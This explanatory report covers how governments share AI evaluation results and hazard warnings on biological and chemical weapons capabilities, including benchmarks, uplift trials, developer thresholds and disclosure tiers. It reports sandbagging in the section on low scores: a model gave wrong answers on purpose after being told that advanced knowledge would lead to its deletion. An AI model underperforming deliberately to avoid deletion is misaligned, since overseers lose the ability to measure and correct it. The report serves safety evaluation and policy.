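# International sharing of evaluation data and hazard reports for biological and chemical AI capabilities

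## National AI institutes and what they could exchange

International sharing of evaluation data and hazard reports means that governments tell each other what they learn by testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The tests cover general-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, and biological AI models, which developers train on biological data such as genetic or protein sequences. The testing produces question sets, scores, warnings and lessons about safeguards, and much of this would be useful to governments that did not run the tests.

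A model released in one country can reach users in almost all the others, but few governments have everything they need to test it thoroughly. Thorough testing requires specialists who know how biological and chemical weapons are made, a secure setting for handling that knowledge, and preferably access to the model before release, with its refusals switched off. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government has treated their newest models as something it can withhold. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A government without access has to rely on what others tell it. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argued that sharing results could keep institutes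 well informed even if only some of them had models to test.

### The institutes

An institute here means a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK announced the first, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry rather than an independent regulator. The Indian Express reported that it had about 100 staff, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government backing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, plus £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

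Despite its funding, UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Its researchers also do not learn how companies trained the models they test.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about it use the name CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

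In May 2026 CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

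CAISI has become a less open partner over the same period. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it still had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still issued guidance on AI incidents in October, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, as described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But foreign institutes lost its assessments of particular models, the part of its work they would have most trouble reproducing.

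The European Union's AI Office differs from both because it works under a statute. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through the Office, to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and Article 101 allows fines for providers that refuse. These powers do not guarantee early access, however. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express.

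The institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and Korea are closer to research centres, and none has a power like the Commission's. Japan houses its institute in its Information-technology Promotion Agency, Korea in a state electronics research institute, and Singapore at Nanyang Technological University. France's INESIA links existing agencies without forming a new legal body. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, whose initials are also CAISI.

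### The Network

These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which governments at the AI Seoul Summit pledged on 21 May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten founding members were the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The membership has not changed since, and China, which has its own institute, is not a member.

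The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The first two contain a weak commitment to share. Members planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", and their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". The other two priorities are qualified by "where appropriate". Each member therefore decides what is appropriate. The statement has no timetable, no list of the kinds of result that members would normally share, and no procedure for one institute to request a finding from another.

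Just before the meeting, Adan and colleagues described reasons for such caution. They expected companies to be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they knew the results would be shared. They also expected governments to withhold findings that touched on national security, and results on biological and chemical weapons are among the clearest examples. An institute might also withhold its elicitation techniques (its ways of getting a model to perform at its best), since a rival could use them to build stronger systems. They saw the Network as more a gathering than an organisation, with no formal procedures for eligibility or decisions.

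Members adopted the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more national in tone, and says the US participates to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two descriptions are compatible, but neither includes a promise to warn other members about a dangerous model.

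The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, as it completed its first best practice document, on how to run evaluations. Its members' next round of guidance will give particular attention to AI agents. With the first document, Canada's institute published a piece on what evaluators should disclose, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" for sensitive material such as chemical and biological datasets. That is a sensible rule for publication, but it leaves open whether an institute should share the withheld material privately with another institute.

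### Where classified knowledge meets AI testing

Knowledge of how biological and chemical weapons work sits largely in defence ministries, national laboratories and intelligence agencies, and much of it is classified. The US government brings that knowledge to AI testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US institute set up on the first day of the San Francisco meeting and chairs. MeriTalk listed the initial members: the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks jointly, and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of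 State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists chemical and biological security among the taskforce's initial subjects.

The present status of the TRAINS taskforce is hard to establish. CAISI's May 2026 announcement described it as active, with evaluators from across government regularly giving feedback through it, and said that the company agreements allowed testing in classified environments. According to the unnamed sources in Hindustan Times, the White House later told CAISI to take the announcement down, and some administration officials were upset because they thought a new executive order directed another group to do work CAISI was already doing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models. TRAINS may be continuing inside that programme or alongside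 it, or it may have ended. For foreign institutes, this means that a civilian agency may no longer decide which findings leave the country.

The American and British institutes also have their own partnership. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, and the institutes planned to share information about the capabilities and risks of models, carry out at least one joint test and explore staff exchanges. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, covering biology among other subjects. The partnership is well suited to sensitive work because the US and UK have shared intelligence for decades. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for evaluating national security risks might best stay among institutes whose countries already share intelligence.

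The partnership came under strain in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from its director to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

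Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The actual gap may have been different. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government. He also said, in remarks carried by The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access has continued since then. In December the institute published results from a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

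The partnership survives, but the episode exposed a weakness in it. If the best-funded institute in the world can lose early access at the request of another government's cyber office, the other members of the Network can hardly count on getting models to test directly, and would depend on exchange with other institutes.

### Four things to exchange

Institutes could pass four things to one another, and each carries its own risks.

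- A test dataset is a set of questions or tasks with the means to mark them. A harmless example is a hundred school chemistry questions with an answer key. A real one closer to the subject is DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US center. The questions concern chemistry that could serve good or bad ends, and the leading models got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.
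- A result is a score or finding together with the conditions that produced it: which version of the model, which tools, how many attempts. "The model answered 70 of the 100 school questions, with a calculator and one try at each" is a result. "The model is good at chemistry" is not, because nobody else could check it or compare it.
- A hazard report is a notice, sent before any harm, that a model has shown a dangerous capability or that a safeguard fails. Suppose that a school's homework assistant must never give out the answers to next week's exam, and a tester finds that it does so when asked in Welsh. A message to other schools using the same assistant would be a hazard report.
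- Mitigation practice is knowledge of which measures lower a risk, and at what cost. A mitigation can be a filter, restricted access or the removal of material from training data. In the school's case it might be a note that a second model, checking each reply, stopped the leaks but also blocked some honest revision questions.

Several other terms come up whenever evaluators discuss these exchanges.

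| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A test of how well a model or a configured system performs specified tasks | Marking a model's answers in a geography quiz |
| Safeguard evaluation | A test of whether controls such as refusals and filters prevent harmful help in a given configuration | Trying to talk the homework assistant into revealing the exam answers |
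| Uplift study | An experiment comparing how people perform a task with and without an AI model | Two groups of beginners bake sourdough, one with a chatbot and one without, and judges score the loaves |
| Proxy task | A harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a harmful one, which evaluators test in its place | Opening a practice padlock instead of a stranger's front door |
| Elicitation | The effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full performance | Giving a model a calculator and worked examples before an arithmetic test |
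| Held-out data | Test questions that evaluators keep private so that nobody can train a model on them | An exam paper in a locked drawer |
| Contamination | The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score | A pupil who saw the paper the night before |
| Information hazard | A risk that arises because true information spreads | An accurate article on which bicycle lock opens with a pen |
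| Attention hazard | A risk that publicity draws malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked | A notice forbidding a prank that no pupil had thought of |
| Incident report | A notice that a defined harmful or unsafe event has already happened | A school tells parents that pupils obtained the exam answers |

### What crosses borders now

Institutes share some results across borders. The American and British institutes produced some together in 2024, including on biology, and the Network has run joint test exercises, the first on general knowledge and languages. UK AISI publishes research that any government can read, and it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it leaves a good deal unpublished and shares that only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express. It is not publicly known whether foreign institutes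 are among the recipients.

UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. There is no public record, however, of one institute giving another a sensitive set of biological or chemical test questions. The US and the UK quite possibly shared some material privately, given their 2024 joint tests, but any account of what they shared would be a guess.

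Knowledge about mitigations instead passes from an institute to a foreign company. UK AISI's testers tell developers, most of them American, where the safeguards failed, and the developers try to fix them and report back. Other institutes benefit when the repaired model reaches their countries, but they do not learn from this what the flaw was or whether another company's model has a similar one.

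Hazard reports have the weakest record of the four. The October guidance from CAISSI, the NSA and CISA advises developers to notify government after an incident in training or testing, so it covers events that have already happened and what a company tells its own authorities. No institute has publicly committed to warning the others when it finds a dangerous biological or chemical capability. If institutes share such warnings today, they do so informally, between officials who already know and trust one another.

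## What tests of chemical and biological capability can show

Evaluators cannot let people make a weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they measure knowledge that a weapon-maker would need or performance on a proxy task. Their tests range from automatically graded question sets to summer-long laboratory trials with more than a hundred volunteers. The expensive tests come closer to measuring the actual risk, but very few of them exist.

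| Test, cheapest first | What goes in | What evaluators score | What a high result permits them to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Some hundreds of expert-written questions with a marking key | Share of correct answers, against a human baseline | The model has knowledge that specialists find hard |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time, in open conversation with the model | The specialists' judgement of how accurate and useful its help was | The model can help on the topics they tried, when an expert is asking |
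| Agent task | A job on a computer, with scientific software and a time limit | Whether the finished product passes set checks | The model can do that step without a person |
| Uplift study on computers | Volunteers with and without a model, working on the same problems | The difference between the groups' answers or plans | People get more from the model than from the internet alone |
| Uplift study in a laboratory | The same, plus benches, materials, safety staff and weeks of work | The difference in physical results | The model changes what people can actually make |

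### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the best-known benchmark in this field, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random selection is right one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten.

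Experts also find the test hard, scoring 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on these questions for 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The best model scored 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled. By the end of that period, OpenAI's o3 was already doing twice as well as expert virologists.

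*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They would presumably have scored higher with more time and colleagues to consult. The comparison is therefore fair as a measure of quick advice, but less so as a measure of what a working laboratory knows.

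Benchmarks also become less useful once models score alike, because an institute that receives a score from abroad can no longer use it to tell one model from another. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of 100 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference of 31%, and the top five were within one percentage point of one another.

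UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, is the best public source for trends over several years. The institute wrote private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the experts in biology. Models passed the experts at the start of 2024, and the best now score about 60% higher than them, which would be a score of around 61%.

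On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best systems roughly 83%. The institute also had models write full laboratory protocols, which automated judges marked out of ten. A score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute verified some of them in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid.

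### Expert red-teaming and agent tasks

A question set covers only what its writers thought of. In expert red-teaming, specialists talk with the model for hours, follow up its answers and probe whatever looks worrying, but the result is the opinion of a few people. Anthropic's assessment of the chemical weapons risk from Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on feedback from three experts. Another institute cannot rerun their judgement, and the record of their questions may be too sensitive to send. Experts also know what to ask and notice wrong answers, so they may get far more out of a model than a beginner would.

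Agent tasks are easier to repeat. The evaluator gives the model a job, a set of tools and a sealed-off computer, and software or a panel of judges checks the result. UK AISI had models design plasmids, circular DNA that biologists use in much of genetic engineering. The models could find and download the right sequences from online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they failed to complete whole designs, for instance because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

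A year later such tasks look easier, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Reflection AI gave models three attempts at each of ten DNA design problems from a SecureBio benchmark. Three open-weight models passed every time, and Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts that counted. These computer-based results do not establish that a supplier would make the DNA or that the pieces would work together in a test tube. Ten problems is also a small sample.

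Beam averaged 27.9% on a second set of ten problems, or 51.6% counting only the best of its three attempts at each problem. The higher figure matters to someone who could recognise a good attempt or could try all three.

### Why a low score may show little

A model can score badly because it lacks the ability or because elicitation was poor, which can happen for mundane reasons. In Reflection AI's virology tests, the instructions used a dollar sign as a placeholder in the answer format, and some models copied it into their answers. The evaluators removed the sign before marking, because the marking software would otherwise have treated these answers as missing and the scores would have understated the models' ability.

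Better tools can raise a model's test score considerably. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

Refusals also lower scores. Reflection AI counted a refusal as a wrong answer on the VCT, so a model that knew the answer but declined to give it would score the same as one that didn't know. This is a serious gap when testing an open-weight model, because users can easily remove trained refusals.

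A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but had seen no case of it happening spontaneously. More recent results for Beam are more worrying because it gave wrong answers without being told to, although the scenario gave it an obvious reason to. In that test, Reflection AI told models that having advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. Beam gave wrong answers often enough for the company to measure how well a second model could spot them, and the second model caught most of them.

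A low score is useful to another government only if the evaluator also reports how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities. A high score is more reliable evidence if the test material wasn't in the model's training data, because a model is very unlikely to pass a hard test by accident.

### Uplift studies on computers

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices and gave them eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with only the internet, while others also had several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the later part, Claude Opus 4.

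Overall, the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they rose by a larger factor than accuracy did.

On the VCT, a virology test, novices with no training in the field scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while virologists without models scored 22.2%. On several benchmarks, however, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% with models, and the models alone scored 49.2%. Many users evidently did not know when to trust the models. On one long virology task, models made no clear difference (53.4% with them, 58.2% without), quite possibly because the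 participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, which would remove the models' advantage if the hard part is finding that paper.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people, from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written tests, including the VCT, though each answered many questions under both conditions. All participants knew which condition they were in. A few found some of the public benchmark questions posted in full online, a problem similar to contamination in tests of AI models.

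UK AISI reports a similar effect for planning. Non-experts who used models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet.

Very small studies are much harder to use. Reflection AI gave ten novices Beam and ten others a rival model, Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to plan dangerous laboratory work on paper. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The Kimi group's mean was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, but a single participant earned about 85% of its points. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the study cannot support that conclusion because no group worked without a model. Groups of ten are also too small to rule out much. If each user had a one-in-four chance of success, all ten would still fail about 6%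 of the time.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly students with almost no laboratory experience, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

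The participants worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus in a laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

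Other measures favoured the models somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. A pooled analysis, which they devised after seeing the data, suggested that using models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

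Models of the same generation, several of them identical, more than quintupled novices' scores on the VCT but made no visible difference to whether people finished the work at the bench. The tasks and the people differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it fits a simple explanation. Suppose a project needs a sound plan, and only one in 20 people with a sound plan also has the manual skill and materials to carry it out. If a model raises the share of people with a sound plan from 30% to 90%, the share who succeed rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, a gain of only three percentage points. A high knowledge score is therefore weak evidence of risk where skill or materials are the bottleneck. It is still some evidence, because the share who succeed has tripled, which would matter if many people tried.

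UK AISI is more positive about how much models help with laboratory work. It reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no numbers. Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture. Where a link does appear, it could be because more motivated volunteers both use the model more and try harder.

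### How many people a trial needs

The result of the trial is easy to overread. The difference between the arms is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is the square root of

p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

where p is the share of people who finished and n the number of people in each arm. This gives 3.8 points, and a 95% interval of −1.4 ± 7.5, or from about −9 to +6. With only nine successes in all, the formula is rough. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives about −10 to +7. The trial is therefore compatible with models having no effect, and also with models doubling the completion rate from under 7% to about 13%.

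Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect a gap that large. The work was much harder for novices than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers calculated that, at the completion rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

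The number of people needed per arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 6% to 12%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or about 350 participants per group. Slightly different versions of the formula give 355, and a one-sided test like the one Hong and colleagues used would need about 280. With 350 per group, the trial would have 700 participants, who would spend nearly 110,000 hours in the laboratory if each attended 39 four-hour sessions.

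No public trial has come near that size, and a single institute would struggle to run one before the models it was testing became obsolete. Five countries could each run a trial about the size of Hong and colleagues' in the same summer and combine the results. Pooling of this kind is probably the strongest purely statistical argument for international exchange in this field. Each site would compare its own two arms first, so that differences between, say, Japanese and Canadian volunteers are not mistaken for an effect of the models. The sites would also need to use the same tasks and marking, or their results would be hard to combine.

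Scoring intermediate steps, which more people reach, is cheaper because it requires fewer participants. But it measures progress through the work, and a person who gets further and still fails has produced nothing. Nobody has settled how much uplift should count as worrying. A rise from 6% to 12% is a reasonable target, but the institutes would have to agree on a target before they started.

### What developers conclude from their own tests

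Developers decide whether to release a model without waiting for trials of that size. They set capability thresholds in advance and judge whether the model has crossed them. Anthropic has two thresholds for this field. A model at the first, CB-1, could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

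Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and released the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its most capable models are closer to CB-2. In June 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

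OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level for biology and chemistry in its Preparedness Framework, which covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the product could give such help.

A developer may treat a model as having a dangerous capability without having demonstrated it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and several question sets. The company added stronger safeguards because these tests had not ruled out a dangerous level of help, but it did not claim they had demonstrated one. A foreign institute told that "this model is at CB-1" learns what the developer decided, but would need the underlying results to know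 how close the decision was.

The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic revised CB-2 from a threshold about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to one about whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new threshold seems higher, though Anthropic called the change a clarification.

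Reflection AI uses a different baseline. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A model could in principle meet Anthropic's definition of CB-1 and still be "Limited" by Reflection's if comparable open-weight models were just as capable, so institutes that exchanged only the labels would misunderstand each other.

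### Chemistry

The public evidence so far is much thinner on chemistry than on biology. Zhang and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Justen studied only biology. UK AISI has private chemistry questions and says models' performance on them is quickly catching up with their performance in biology, but the protocol-writing tasks for which it gives detailed results are all biological. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark also covers chemistry. No public laboratory trial has tested whether models help novices with chemistry.

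In one report, Reflection AI tested biological capability with four sets of knowledge questions, two kinds of agent task, a test of refusals and a human study. Its only benchmark for chemical weapons was WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with Beam at 62.4%. Guessing would give 25%, and the report gives no expert score for comparison.

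Reflection AI's method made this benchmark an even weaker test. The models could reason at length before answering in biology, but in chemistry the evaluators only recorded which of the letters A to D the model rated most likely to come next, with no chance to reason first. Beam's modest result may reflect this method more than its ability in chemistry. The company also had a third-party evaluation to draw on, and rated the chemical risk "Limited" as well.

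Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, which hides the difference between a model's chemical and biological capabilities. The threat models behind the Claude Opus 4 decision focused on biology. If a later CB-1 verdict rests mainly on virology tests, a chemical weapons specialist can learn little from it.

It is unclear how far the biological findings apply to chemical weapons. Making a chemical weapon in quantity requires precursors, many of which governments control, so materials may be more of a bottleneck than in biology, and knowledge less of one. Laboratory trials would also be difficult to run safely, because untrained people improvising chemical reactions can hurt themselves even when the product is harmless. But it would be fairly inexpensive to test models with questions about planning and harmless reactions, using a proper expert baseline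 and giving the model time to reason, and several institutes could share the work of writing the questions.

### Biological AI models

Unlike a language model, which takes a request in words and returns advice, a biological AI model takes a genetic or protein sequence, or a description of a wanted property, and returns a prediction or a new sequence. Most such models cannot converse and are not trained to refuse requests, so conversational red-teaming is of little use. Evaluators instead withhold some laboratory measurements from the model and check how closely its predictions match them.

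A language model might teach a beginner what specialists already know, while a biological model might help a specialist design something that does not exist in nature. The capabilities of concern in biological models are predicting or designing traits that make a biological agent more harmful, such as the ability to spread easily or resist treatment. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu and colleagues (2025) argued that evaluators should prioritize capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test for them before a model's release.

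Proxy tasks are even more necessary here, because confirming that a dangerous design works would mean making it, which is reckless and in many places illegal. Evaluators can test a model on harmless viruses or proteins and assume that the skill carries over to dangerous ones. It may not carry over if the developer removed data on dangerous viruses from the training set. Evaluators would then also have to check whether someone could restore the missing ability with a little further training.

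A test can be contaminated even if its sequences are absent from the training data, because the data may include close evolutionary relatives that make the prediction easy. Evaluators therefore have to hold back whole families of sequences rather than single ones.

Uplift studies of these models would need trained scientists as participants, who are scarcer and more expensive than students. That need may change as language models become able to run scientific software for their users. UK AISI already gives its agents bioinformatics packages, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis than the models in their trial. When an agent operates a biological model for a beginner, the beginner needs less expertise, and an evaluator who tests the agent and the biological model separately would miss this effect.

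## Deciding who may see which information

The material from a single evaluation varies widely in sensitivity. An account of how a safeguard failed could be all an attacker needs, while the number of questions in a test is useless to them. An institute therefore has to sort its findings by sensitivity before sending them abroad. Several groups have suggested ways to do this, all of which are still proposals.

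Information hazards and attention hazards need different remedies. A reader could learn something dangerous from a test question that names an organism and the step at which most attempts fail, so the evaluator can black out those words and publish the rest. Readers learn no biology from a report that singles out one model as both knowledgeable about pathogens and badly guarded, but a malicious reader learns which model to try. Blacking out technical detail does not remove this attention hazard, because the report's main finding identifies the model.

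### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most detailed scheme for biological tests is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. It divides the contents of an evaluation into 18 items and assigns each to the public, to trusted networks or to a few private recipients. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and its members have agreed to share warnings with one another.

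| Tier | Item | What evaluators would share at this tier | Can the result change the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | What the evaluation investigates | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | The field, and perhaps the sub-field | Sub-field only |
| Public | High-level methods | Whether it was a benchmark, red-teaming or a trial, with one redacted question from any benchmark | No |
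| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Everything | No |
| Public | Participant profile | Volunteers' training in biology and experience with AI | Level of detail only |
| Public | Models tested | Names, without pointing to especially vulnerable models | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Harmless examples, presented as such | Yes |
| Public | Analysis methodology | How the evaluators calculated their numbers | Yes |
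| Public | Key high-level findings | Accuracy, human baseline and general level of risk | Yes |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Everything | No |
| Public | Study limitations | Statistical power, bias and how far the results generalise | No |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models | Who might cause harm, and by what route | Yes |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Detailed design, including sensitive or proprietary materials | No |
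| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis | What results on proxy tasks imply about real harm | Yes |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements | Elicitation techniques, such as added tools or further training | Yes |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities | Which model fails, and how | Yes |
| Private | Training data | Data used to make a model better at a biology benchmark | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Unpublished test material | No |

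The Forum's middle tier, trusted networks, includes relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. The private tier is for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, meaning the developer and sometimes a government agency. The Forum does not discuss foreign governments, but an institute abroad seems to qualify for the middle tier because it is a government agency. To receive a private dataset or details of a vulnerability, it would have to show that the information bears on a decision it must make. An institute could probably show that if people in its country already use the model.

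The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### When a result changes the tier

By default, the Forum says evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard. Evaluators may therefore withhold the same kind of information in one evaluation that they publish in another. If a test shows that a model knows little virology, the evaluators can name the model, publish the score and explain their analysis. If it shows that the model gives dangerous help that its filters do not stop, they may publish only an overall level of risk.

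The Forum's advice is inconsistent about released models with serious, unfixed flaws, which are the ones that foreign governments most need to hear about. In its guidance on naming models, the Forum favours identifying any publicly available model, because outside security experts can then work on the problem. In its guidance on results-dependent information, it advises against publishing the name of a model with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk, and makes no exception for released models. An institute could reconcile the two by telling other institutes immediately and the public later, but the Forum does not say this explicitly.

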